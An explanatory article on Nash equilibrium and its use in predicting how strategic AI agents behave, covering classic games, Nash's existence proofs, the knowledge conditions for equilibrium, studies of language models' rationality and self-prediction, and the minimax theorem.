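# Nash equilibrium and the behaviour of strategic AI systems

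## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what counts as a strategy for an AI?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant in an interaction, such that no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea as a graduate student at Princeton, in a paper of about one page published in January 1950. It became the central concept of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what all the parties choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price competition, and biologists use it to explain conflict between animals. AI researchers use it to train and test game-playing programs and, increasingly, to predict what will happen when many AI systems act in the same environment.

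Suppose two AI agents, working for different companies, must each send a heavy computing job to one of two equally good servers. They choose at the same moment and cannot talk to each other. A server can finish one such job before the deadline, but if it gets both, both will be late. The first agent's best choice depends on where it expects the second to send its job, and the second's depends on what it expects of the first, so this reasoning can continue forever. Nash instead looked for combinations of choices in which each choice is best given the other. Sending the first agent's job to server 1 and the second's to server 2 is such a combination. Sending both to server 1 is not, because either agent could meet the deadline by moving its job to server 2.

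### The equilibrium condition

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For an AI agent, the analyst has to choose what the payoff measures. It could be the profit of the company that deployed the agent, the reward used to train it, or the goal the trained system actually pursues. These can differ, and the equilibria depend on which one the analyst chooses.

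A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. With a pure strategy, the simplest kind, a player always takes the same action. With a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, a tax inspector might audit one return in fifty at random. A mixed strategy's value to the player is its expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

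A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everybody plays a best response to everybody else. Write $s_i$ for the strategy of player $i$, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of all the other players, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. The strategies marked with a star form a Nash equilibrium if

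$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } s_i .$$

The condition covers only changes by one player at a time, so a combination of strategies can be an equilibrium even if two players would both gain by changing together. Every player may also be worse off in an equilibrium than in some other outcome.

To check for a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to test whether any player could gain by switching to a pure strategy, even though there are infinitely many mixed ones. Nash pointed out in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that the payoff of a mix is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so no mix can beat the best single action. It also follows that every action a player takes with positive probability at an equilibrium must be a best response. A player who mixes two actions must therefore be indifferent between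 them, so one can find mixed equilibria by hand by setting their payoffs equal.

Real systems seldom meet the equilibrium condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. Let $g_i$ be the amount that player $i$ would gain by switching to a best response while the other players keep their strategies. If no player's $g_i$ exceeds some small number ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium when ε = 0. Exploitability combines the gains into one number that is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but papers combine them differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a widely used software framework for research on learning in games, defines exploitability in two-player games with a constant total payoff as the average of the two gains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds them and calls the sum the duality gap. The sum is twice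 the average, so a reader comparing published figures should check which one each paper reports.

### Four small games

Four two-player, two-action games cover most of what can happen. In each cell of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Game (action A / action B) | Both play A | 1 plays A, 2 plays B | 1 plays B, 2 plays A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
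| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Different-server game (server 1 / server 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperation is never a best response, so no equilibrium can give it any probability, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, recount that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the game at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, as an experiment to show that Nash's equilibrium would not always predict behaviour well. Albert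 Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard and invented the story of the two prisoners. People who play the game for money often cooperate to some degree. Holt and Roth still find the equilibrium informative because it explains why this cooperation is hard to sustain.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to zero. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since the loser would always want to switch. Now suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. These are equal only at $q = 1/2$. At any other $q$, player 1 would have a single best action and player 2 would have a single best reply to it, so both would be playing pure strategies, which can't be an equilibrium. The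 same argument applies to player 1's probability of showing heads, so the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time, for an expected payoff of zero each.

If player 1 in this game shows heads 60% of the time while player 2 stays at 50%, player 2 can gain 0.2 per round by always showing tails, and player 1 can gain nothing by changing strategy. This pair of strategies is a 0.2-equilibrium. Its exploitability is 0.2 if one adds the two players' gains and 0.1 if one averages them.

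The stag hunt has three equilibria. If both players hunt the stag, each gets 4 and would drop to 3 by switching to hares. If both hunt hares, each gets 3 and would drop to 0 by going after the stag alone. The third equilibrium is mixed. If the other player hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hares always yields 3, so a player is indifferent only when $p = 3/4$. When both hunt the stag with that probability, each gets 3 on average. This equilibrium is fragile because even a slight change in a player's estimate of $p$ makes one choice better, the stag above 75% and hares below it. Both players therefore need to be at least 75% confident in each other for hunting the stag to be worthwhile.

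The different-server game models the two scheduling agents. It has two pure equilibria, with the first agent on server 1 and the second on server 2 or the other way round, and each gives both agents a payoff of 1. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which both agents toss a fair coin, so they collide half the time and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. Both pure equilibria require the agents to behave differently, although nothing in the game distinguishes one agent from the other. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, meaning one that respects all the game's symmetries. In this game the symmetric equilibrium is the coin toss, which gives the agents a lower expected payoff than either pure equilibrium.

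### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

The four games have one, one, three and three equilibria. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. John von Neumann had already proved this for two-player zero-sum games. In those games, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does.

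The proof that Nash gave in 1951 turns the search for an equilibrium into the search for a point that a certain adjustment rule leaves where it is. Take any combination of mixed strategies $s$. For each player $i$ and action $a$, compute how much better the player would do by switching to $a$ outright, counting a loss as zero:

$$\varphi_i(a) = \max\bigl(0,\; u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\bigr).$$

Then shift probability towards the actions that would have done better. If $s_i(a)$ is the present probability of action $a$, the new one is

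$$s_i'(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + \varphi_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b \varphi_i(b)} .$$

The division keeps the probabilities adding up to one. In matching pennies, if player 1 plays heads 60% of the time and player 2 plays heads 50% of the time, switching to always playing tails would raise player 2's expected payoff by 0.2. The rule therefore raises player 2's probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58.

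If two players have two actions each, two probabilities describe their strategies, so every combination of strategies is a point in a square. In larger games, the combinations fill a shape with more dimensions, which also has no holes and includes its edges. The rule moves each point of this shape to a point in the same shape. It is continuous, meaning that nearby points land near each other. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any such rule leaves at least one point in place. In one dimension, the rule's graph is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the output equals the input.

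We still have to show that a point that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Every player gives positive probability to at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average, because the payoffs in an average cannot all exceed it. For that action $\varphi$ is zero, so the rule only divides its probability by $1 + \sum_b \varphi_i(b)$. If the rule leaves the point unchanged, this probability has not shrunk, so the sum must be zero. Then no player can gain by switching to another action, which is the equilibrium condition.

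*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives the earlier and shorter proof, which works directly with best responses. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other combination, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. A combination may have many counters, so the proof requires a fixed-point theorem for rules that send each point to a set of points. Shizuo Kakutani had proved one in 1941, and David Gale suggested using it. Kakutani's theorem requires these sets to be convex, which they are because any blend of two best responses is also a best response.

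Nash's theorem depends on both mixed strategies and finiteness. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if players cannot mix, and an infinite game may have none even if they can. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, a larger number can always beat any choice. The theorem proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that players who keep adjusting their strategies will ever reach one.

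### Why anyone should care about such a point

A combination of strategies can satisfy the Nash equilibrium condition even if no one has a reason to play it or expect it. Holt and Roth distinguish three ways of connecting this condition to behaviour.

One argument for Nash equilibrium treats it as advice. If an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when the others follow it. Holt and Roth describe this as an "announcement test", in which all the players announce their strategies at once and nobody wants to reconsider. Players using mixed strategies must announce their probabilities rather than the action they draw. In matching pennies, a player can safely announce that they will flip a fair coin, but if they announce how it landed, the opponent can use that to win the round. The argument also assumes that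 every player gets matching advice, which is a strong assumption for a developer who controls one agent among strangers.

On another reading, an equilibrium is a possible resting point of a process in which individuals, genes or learning programs adjust their behaviour towards better results. If the process stops, it stops where no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour. This reading doesn't assume rationality. On the last reading, an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement, which the parties keep without courts or penalties because each wants to keep it if the others do. If the two scheduling agents could talk, they might agree on who takes which server, and neither would have a reason to cheat. An agreement to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma would not be self-enforcing, because each party would do better by breaking it.

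Nash described two of these interpretations himself, but only in his doctoral thesis. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held in the week Nash received the Nobel prize, quotes the passages. Nash called the first interpretation rationalistic and idealising. The game takes place once, and the players are rational and know its full structure. A theory that predicts their play should make a single prediction, and the players should be able to work it out for themselves. If the prediction were not an equilibrium, some player who had worked it out would act against it, and the theory would refute itself. The economist Eric van Damme pointed out at the seminar that this argument depends heavily on the prediction being unique. The stag hunt has three equilibria, and the argument gives no way to choose between them.

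The other interpretation, which Nash called "mass action", assumes far less about the players. Each position in the game has a large population behind it, and chance picks one member from each population for every round. The members need not understand the game or reason about it. They only learn from experience how well each action does. If the frequencies of the actions settle down and the members have learned which actions are best, then only best responses are still in use, and the frequencies form an equilibrium. No individual has to randomise. In matching pennies, a population in which half the members always show heads and the other half always show tails plays the mixed strategy as a whole. The economist Jörgen Weibull showed at the same seminar that the kind of learning matters. If the members only imitate one another, a population of only cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma will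 go on cooperating, because there are no defectors whose better results the others could see. The population's behaviour is then constant but not an equilibrium, and a few defectors would upset it.

AI systems can fit either description. An agent that reasons through a one-off negotiation is closer to Nash's rational player, while a fleet of trading agents that its owner retrains every week on the results of thousands of encounters is closer to the population.

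### What counts as a strategy for an AI

In the four games, a strategy was one action or a mix of two. For an AI system, a strategy could be the action it takes, the policy its developer trains, the prompt its user writes, or the code its programmer submits. Each definition allows different deviations, and in an equilibrium no player can gain by making one of those deviations alone. The same pair of systems can therefore be in equilibrium under one definition of a strategy but not under another.

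If the strategy is a single action, the prisoner's dilemma has its one bad equilibrium and there is little more to say.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent may observe. In most AI systems trained by trial and error, it is a neural network. Nash already used strategies of this kind in the simplified three-player poker game that ends the 1951 paper, where a strategy lists the probability of betting or calling in each situation that can arise. In the game's only equilibrium, the player who acts last gains 0.243 per hand on average, at the expense of the two who act earlier. When policies are the strategies, a player deviates by swapping one whole policy for another, and finding the best deviation is a training problem. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses the fact that once one agent's policy is fixed, the other faces an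 ordinary single-agent environment, and the best policy for that environment is the best response.

Policies make the biggest difference in repeated games, where the same players meet many times and remember earlier rounds. To compare streams of payoffs, one uses a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff that arrives $t$ rounds from now counts $\delta^t$ times as much as the same payoff today, either because the player is impatient or because the game may end before then. If the player receives $u_t$ in round $t$, the total, scaled so that it is comparable with a single round, is

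$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u_t .$$

Suppose both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma follow the policy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". Each gets 3 in every round, for a normalized discounted total of 3. A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a total of at most $5(1-\delta) + \delta = 5 - 4\delta$. This is no better than cooperating as long as δ is at least 1/2, so both players following the policy is then an equilibrium, even though no equilibrium of the single round includes cooperation. Constant defection by both is also an equilibrium, and there are many others.

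The operator of an agent built on a large language model often controls it by choosing the prompt. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) therefore defines equilibrium over prompts, with the model held fixed. This equilibrium can differ from one over actions because a model may be unable to produce some strategies under any available prompt. For example, a model might play matching pennies as player 1, who wins when the pennies match, and show heads at least 60% of the time whatever the prompt. Player 2 will then always show tails, and the operator can do no better than a prompt that produces heads 60% of the time. Neither side can improve, so they are in equilibrium over prompts, but player 1 loses an average of 0.2 per round, whereas both players would break even in the equilibrium over actions.

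A strategy can also be a program that reads the other players' programs before it acts. *Program equilibrium*, a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, showed that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even when the game is played only once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites this result in discussing whether AI agents call for new equilibrium concepts.

If thousands of people or software agents take their instructions from the same model, the strategic player may be the model's provider. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma in the table with 5 subtracted from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. One provider guides 90% of the clients in each role and another guides the remaining 10%. Clients meet at random and follow their instructions, and each provider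 tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect.

The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so any defection it recommends mostly hurts its own clients. With the table's payoffs, its clients average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, against the 1 they would get if it told them all to defect. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If every client chose independently, they would all defect and get 1. Shaki and colleagues also prove that shared instructions can alter the equilibria of a single round only if some provider guides clients in more than one role. If one provider advised only buyers and another advised only sellers, the equilibria of the original game would not change.

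## What must agents know about each other for equilibrium to be a sound prediction?

In an equilibrium between two agents, each chooses a best response to what the other actually does. Game theorists call a player rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs can be wrong, so rationality alone does not guarantee equilibrium, and the prediction also depends on what the agents know about each other.

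### What follows from rationality alone

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how much one can predict from rationality alone. Both concluded that players will choose rationalizable actions. A rationalizable action is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. Every action to which that belief gives positive probability must also be a best response to some belief about what the first player will do, and so on without end.

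In a two-player game, the rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated elimination. Each round deletes every action that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, and the next round applies the same test to the smaller game that remains, until there is nothing left to delete. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round deletes cooperation and leaves only defection, so rationality is enough to predict the equilibrium.

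In matching pennies, this procedure deletes nothing. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 could show heads because it expects heads from player 2. Player 2 would show heads if it expected tails from player 1. Player 1 would show tails if it expected tails from player 2, and player 2 would show tails if it expected heads from player 1, which brings us back to the first step. Each of the four actions is a best response to another, so all of them are rationalizable, although the game has only one equilibrium.

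Rational players can also do badly. In the stag hunt, suppose that player 1 is 90% confident that player 2 will hunt the stag, while player 2 is 90% confident that player 1 will hunt hares. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 75% confident that the other will hunt it too, so player 1 hunts the stag, player 2 hunts hares, and player 1 gets nothing. Both players chose rationally, and each may even have been certain that the other was rational, but each was wrong about what the other expected.

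Bernheim concluded that predicting equilibrium requires a psychological assumption beyond rationality, and that this assumption is plausible only in some games. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player has four actions, and the only equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 3. Two of each player's other actions are also rationalizable, because they form a cycle of best responses like the one in matching pennies. If the players keep to those actions and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, so both would prefer this to the equilibrium.

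### What knowledge is enough

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players must know for equilibrium to follow. They first observed that if every player is rational and knows its own payoffs and what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best response to the others.

The observation requires only mutual knowledge of the choices, meaning that everyone knows them. The players need not know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational. Common knowledge is a much stronger condition, in which everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. If an operator sends the same schedule to two agents separately, the schedule is mutual knowledge, but neither agent can tell whether the other has received it. If the operator announces the schedule to both agents in each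 other's presence, it comes close to being common knowledge.

This observation can't explain play in matching pennies. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so two rational players can never both know what the other will show. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore work with conjectures, the probabilities a player gives to each thing the others might do. On this view, each player picks a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes the other player's uncertainty about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that game theorists still disagree about whether to read mixed strategies this way or as real randomisation.

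The theorem for two players is that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational. Any action of player 1 to which player 2's conjecture gives positive probability must therefore be a best response to player 1's conjecture, because otherwise player 2 would be sure that player 1 won't take it. The same argument applies to player 2's actions. Every action with positive probability in either conjecture is thus a best response to the other conjecture, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium.

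Matching pennies illustrates the proof. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 will show heads with probability 60%. Player 2's best response is tails. Player 1 knows this, so it is certain that player 2 will show tails and will show tails too. But player 2 also knows player 1's conjecture, so it should be certain that player 1 will show tails, which contradicts the 60%. The players avoid such a contradiction only if each thinks the other will show heads with probability 50%.

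The agents' conjectures are in equilibrium here, but their actions need not be. In the different-server game, each agent may think the other equally likely to pick either server. Those conjectures form the mixed equilibrium, and they make either server a best response. So both agents can send their jobs to server 1 and miss the deadline without any failure of rationality or knowledge. The stag hunters, by contrast, did not meet one of the theorem's conditions. If player 1 had known that player 2 expected it to hunt hares, it would have done so.

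### Three or more players

With three players, two of them may disagree about what the third will do, and a player may think that the choices of the other two are linked. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case needs two stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. If the payoffs and the players' rationality are also mutual knowledge, then each player's opponents all hold the same conjecture about that player, and the conjectures form an equilibrium. The theorem does not require common knowledge of the game or of rationality, which earlier writers had often assumed was necessary.

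One of the paper's examples shows what can happen without a common prior. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, and player 3 can bet on the result. The bet pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they differ, while staying out always pays 2. Player 3's choice doesn't affect the other two. In the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each show heads half the time, so the bet pays 1.5 on average and player 3 stays out.

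Now suppose player 3 thinks that each of the others is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that their pennies will match with probability three quarters. The bet is then worth 2.25, so player 3 takes it. Players 1 and 2 each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect player 3 to bet. Suppose all of this is common knowledge, along with the payoffs and everyone's rationality. The players agree on the probability of each individual action, but their conjectures are not an equilibrium, because betting is not a best response when players 1 and 2 independently choose heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1 thinks the probability of a match is one half whichever side it shows, and no difference in information explains why player 3 thinks it is three quarters.

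A common prior alone does not fix this. Aumann and Brandenburger use the same bet to construct a case with a common prior in which all the conjectures are mutual knowledge but still do not form an equilibrium. Adding any finite number of further levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" does not help.

*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) sets out how these assumptions build on one another. If players have common knowledge of rationality, they choose rationalizable strategies. If they also share a common prior, their choices follow a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions in which no player gains by departing from their recommended action. For a Nash equilibrium, the choices must also be independent under that prior.

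None of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions is necessary for equilibrium. They point out that players can "blunder into" one without knowing much about anything. Players can also learn from repeated play what to expect. If a group of agents fails one of the conditions, an analyst has one less reason to predict equilibrium, but has not shown that the agents will do something else.

### Can rationality and correct beliefs conflict?

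Knowing another player's conjecture is a demanding condition. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her, but they don't want to make too much of it. Bastianello and Ismail (2022), in *Rationality and correctness in n-player games*, replace this condition with a "mutual assumption of rationality and correctness", meaning that players assume everyone is rational and has correct beliefs. They prove that this assumption holds in every two-player zero-sum game but can fail in games with *n* players, so rationality and correct beliefs, in their sense, are not always compatible. The result does not contradict Nash's existence theorem, so the new assumption must require more than best responses to correct beliefs. How damaging the result is depends on whether one accepts this stronger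 requirement.

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, defend the concept without asking what players know. They consider theories that assign at least one set of strategies to every finite game, and ask which of these theories are coherent from one game to the next. They impose three axioms:

- *Consequentialism*: if a game contains two copies of an action with identical payoffs for everyone, a player may split probability between them in any way, and deleting one copy changes nothing else.
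- *Consistency*: strategies that the players would use in each of two games are also strategies they would use if they had to choose before a coin toss decided which of the two they were playing.
- *Rationality*: if one action beats all of a player's other actions whatever the opponents do, the player takes it with positive probability.

The only theory that satisfies all three axioms assigns to each game all of its Nash equilibria. Brandl and Brandt also prove that if payoffs are on a common scale and renaming actions makes no difference, any theory that comes close enough to satisfying the axioms predicts only ε-equilibria.

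Rationalizability violates the consistency axiom. Suppose player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 between left and right. In one game, player 1 gets 4 from A if player 2 chooses right, 2 from B if player 2 chooses left, and zero otherwise. In the other game, left and right are swapped. B is rationalizable in both games, but justifying it requires opposite beliefs about player 2. If a coin toss decides the game, player 1 gets an average of 2 from A and 1 from B whatever player 2 does, so B is no longer rationalizable.

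This is a good argument for an analyst who wants one coherent theory for all games. It is less persuasive about what two particular agents will do, because agents who have never met may well hold different beliefs in different games. It also doesn't narrow down the equilibria, because any theory that drops some of them, such as the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, violates an axiom.

### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

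The two-player theorem requires each agent to know the other's payoffs. A company whose agent negotiates purchases has good reason to hide what it would pay, and the agent's goal is usually set in a prompt that the other side cannot see. These points are inferred from how companies use agents, but there is also direct evidence that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its payoffs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that language models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes, then offered the models outcomes they ranked highly in return for better work. They concluded that such consistent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings.

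Evidence is mixed on whether language models maximise anything stable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found significant incoherence in the preferences of even the most capable models tested, though less when the models had time to reason. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that newer models' choices between gambles have become much more stable and closer to risk-neutral. It suggests that models increasingly calculate expected values, as a rational player in these theorems does. However, they can do this when a gamble's numbers are stated, and negotiations often don't provide such numbers. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that models' personas drift over long conversations and long agentic sessions. If a model's goals drift too, which is an inference, an opponent who knew its payoffs at the start might not know them by the end. Even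 an agent with stable goals must act on its beliefs, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models can fail to do so.

A number-guessing game can test whether AI agents expect each other to be rational. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should name more than that. If everyone sees this, nobody should name more than 44, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. A player who doubts that the others will reason this far should name a higher number.

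In Kim's experiment, 21 of the models gave clearly lower numbers when the prompt described the opponents as AI models. The typical answer in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but the models had no actual opponents, and the words "AI models" may just have prompted the textbook answer. Some models also stayed far from 0 however the prompt described the opponents. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically answered 50 and Claude 3 Haiku 33, so an agent that assumes every AI will reason its way to the equilibrium can be wrong.

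Correct beliefs are the hardest condition to meet, especially in a first encounter. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) notes that assuming them may be inappropriate when players have few or no precedents. Two agents with the same base model might still form correct beliefs, since each could ask what it would do in the other's place. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers some support. The study asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the text itself. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity would explain. But even within a single model, answers and probabilities agreed only weakly on grammar, at about 0.25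 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An outsider with enough data may predict a model as well as a copy of that model would. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how their own or each other's behaviour would change under different conditions. A model trained on data about the other predicted it as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found instead that a model explains itself better than even a more capable model can, but it tested explanations of internal computations rather than predictions of behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than others, because they have access to their own learned abstractions. A copy has the same abstractions and similar behaviour, so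 it should be a good predictor on either view. These experiments did not test strategic choices, so applying their results to games is an inference.

Published weights could supply correct beliefs more directly. A language model usually draws its outputs at random, so its mixed strategy is a real set of probabilities, which anyone with the weights can estimate by running the model many times. Aumann and Brandenburger's opening observation also covers players who really randomise, provided that their probabilities are mutual knowledge, so two rational agents who could each measure the other's probabilities would be in equilibrium. To measure them in practice, each would need the other's prompt, tools and sampling settings as well as its weights. Both agents would also have to be rational. If a model couldn't show heads less than 60% of the time in matching pennies, publishing its weights would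 give its opponent correct beliefs, but the two would still not play the equilibrium over actions.

A shared base model may also bring agents closer to a common prior, though this too is an inference. Two copies with different prompts resemble players who started with the same probabilities and then received different information. Fine-tuning the copies separately is more of a problem because it can change the starting probabilities.

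But sharing a model makes independence less likely. Suppose two agents with the same model must each choose between two suppliers, and the model picks one of the suppliers 85% of the time. A third agent that doesn't know which supplier the model picks more often should give each agent even odds of choosing either one. It should also expect the two choices to match about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745), whereas independent choices would match half the time. This kind of belief led player 3 to bet on matching pennies, and it is reasonable here. Correlated equilibrium allows for such links between choices, so it is often a safer prediction than Nash equilibrium for agents that run on the same model.

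## When should an agent play its part of an equilibrium?

Predicting an equilibrium means predicting what every agent will do, but a developer usually controls only one agent and has to decide whether it should play its part when the others may not play theirs. Playing its part is usually safe in two-player zero-sum games, because of a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem does not apply when there are more players or when the players' interests partly coincide, and an agent that plays its part in those games can do badly.

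### The minimax theorem

In the following game, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses top with probability $p$. Its expected payoff is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ if the column player chooses left and $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ if the column player chooses right. Raising $p$ increases the first payoff and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 2/5$. The row player then gets 1/5 on average whatever the column player does. No other mix guarantees as much. If it mixes evenly, for example, it gets 1/2 on average against left but 0 against right, so an opponent who notices can hold it to 0.

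The same calculation works for the column player. If it chooses left with probability 2/5, it loses 1/5 on average whichever row the other player picks. The row player can therefore guarantee itself 1/5 on average, and the column player can prevent it from getting more, so 1/5 is the value of the game.

The minimax theorem is that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' mixed strategies and $u(x, y)$ is the row player's expected payoff, then

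$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

The left side is what the row player can secure if it must announce its probabilities first, and the right side is what it can secure if the column player must. Going first can't help, so the left side is never larger. The theorem shows that going first doesn't hurt either, as long as players can mix. Without mixing, it does hurt. A row player who must name a single row can be sure only of −1, and a column player who must name a single column will lose at least 1.

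Nash's existence theorem gives a short proof. Take any equilibrium and call the row player's payoff in it $v$. The column player has no better reply to the row player's strategy, and in a zero-sum game a better reply for the column player would leave the row player worse off. So if the row player keeps to its equilibrium strategy, the column player cannot push the row player's payoff below $v$. By the same argument, the row player cannot earn more than $v$ against the column player's equilibrium strategy.

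Equilibrium is therefore good advice here. The player doesn't need correct beliefs about its opponent, which were the hardest condition to meet when equilibrium served as a prediction. The player gets at least $v$ on average even if the opponent is irrational or knows the player's exact probabilities, though it can lose any single round.

Equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. If a game has several, the row player's strategy from one and the column player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium, because the row player can still guarantee itself $v$ and the column player can still keep it from getting more. So two developers lose nothing if they compute different equilibria. But in the different-server game, which is not zero-sum, two agents that follow different equilibria can both end up on server 1.

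Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. Let $g$ be the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's current strategy. The row player's strategy then secures at least $v - g$, because the best response to the column player's strategy earns at least $v$, and $g$ is the difference between that payoff and the row player's worst-case payoff. A program with low measured exploitability therefore has a guarantee almost as good as that of an exact equilibrium strategy.

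### What a safe strategy gives up

Suppose the column player in the game above always chooses left. Always choosing top would earn the row player 2 per round, while the equilibrium strategy earns 1/5. In this game the equilibrium strategy earns 1/5 against every opponent, so it never profits from an opponent's mistakes. A row player who believes that the probability of left is above 2/5 expects to earn more by choosing top every time. But it loses 1 in every round that the opponent plays right, whether because the belief was wrong or because the opponent noticed the pattern and switched. Choosing top and bottom with equal probability risks less for a smaller gain. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, it raises the payoff against left from 1/5 to 1/2 and lowers the payoff against right from 1/5 to 0.

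Other mistakes lower the opponent's payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the game had a third column in which the column player loses 3 whichever row the other player picks. A sensible column player would never use it, so the equilibrium would stay the same, but one who did use it would give the row player 3 instead of 1/5. Complicated games allow many such mistakes, so a program that plays an equilibrium strategy can beat people by a wide margin without modelling them.

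An equilibrium strategy is therefore the right choice against an opponent who is strong, unknown or quick to adapt. A best response earns more against a weak opponent whose habits the agent knows well.
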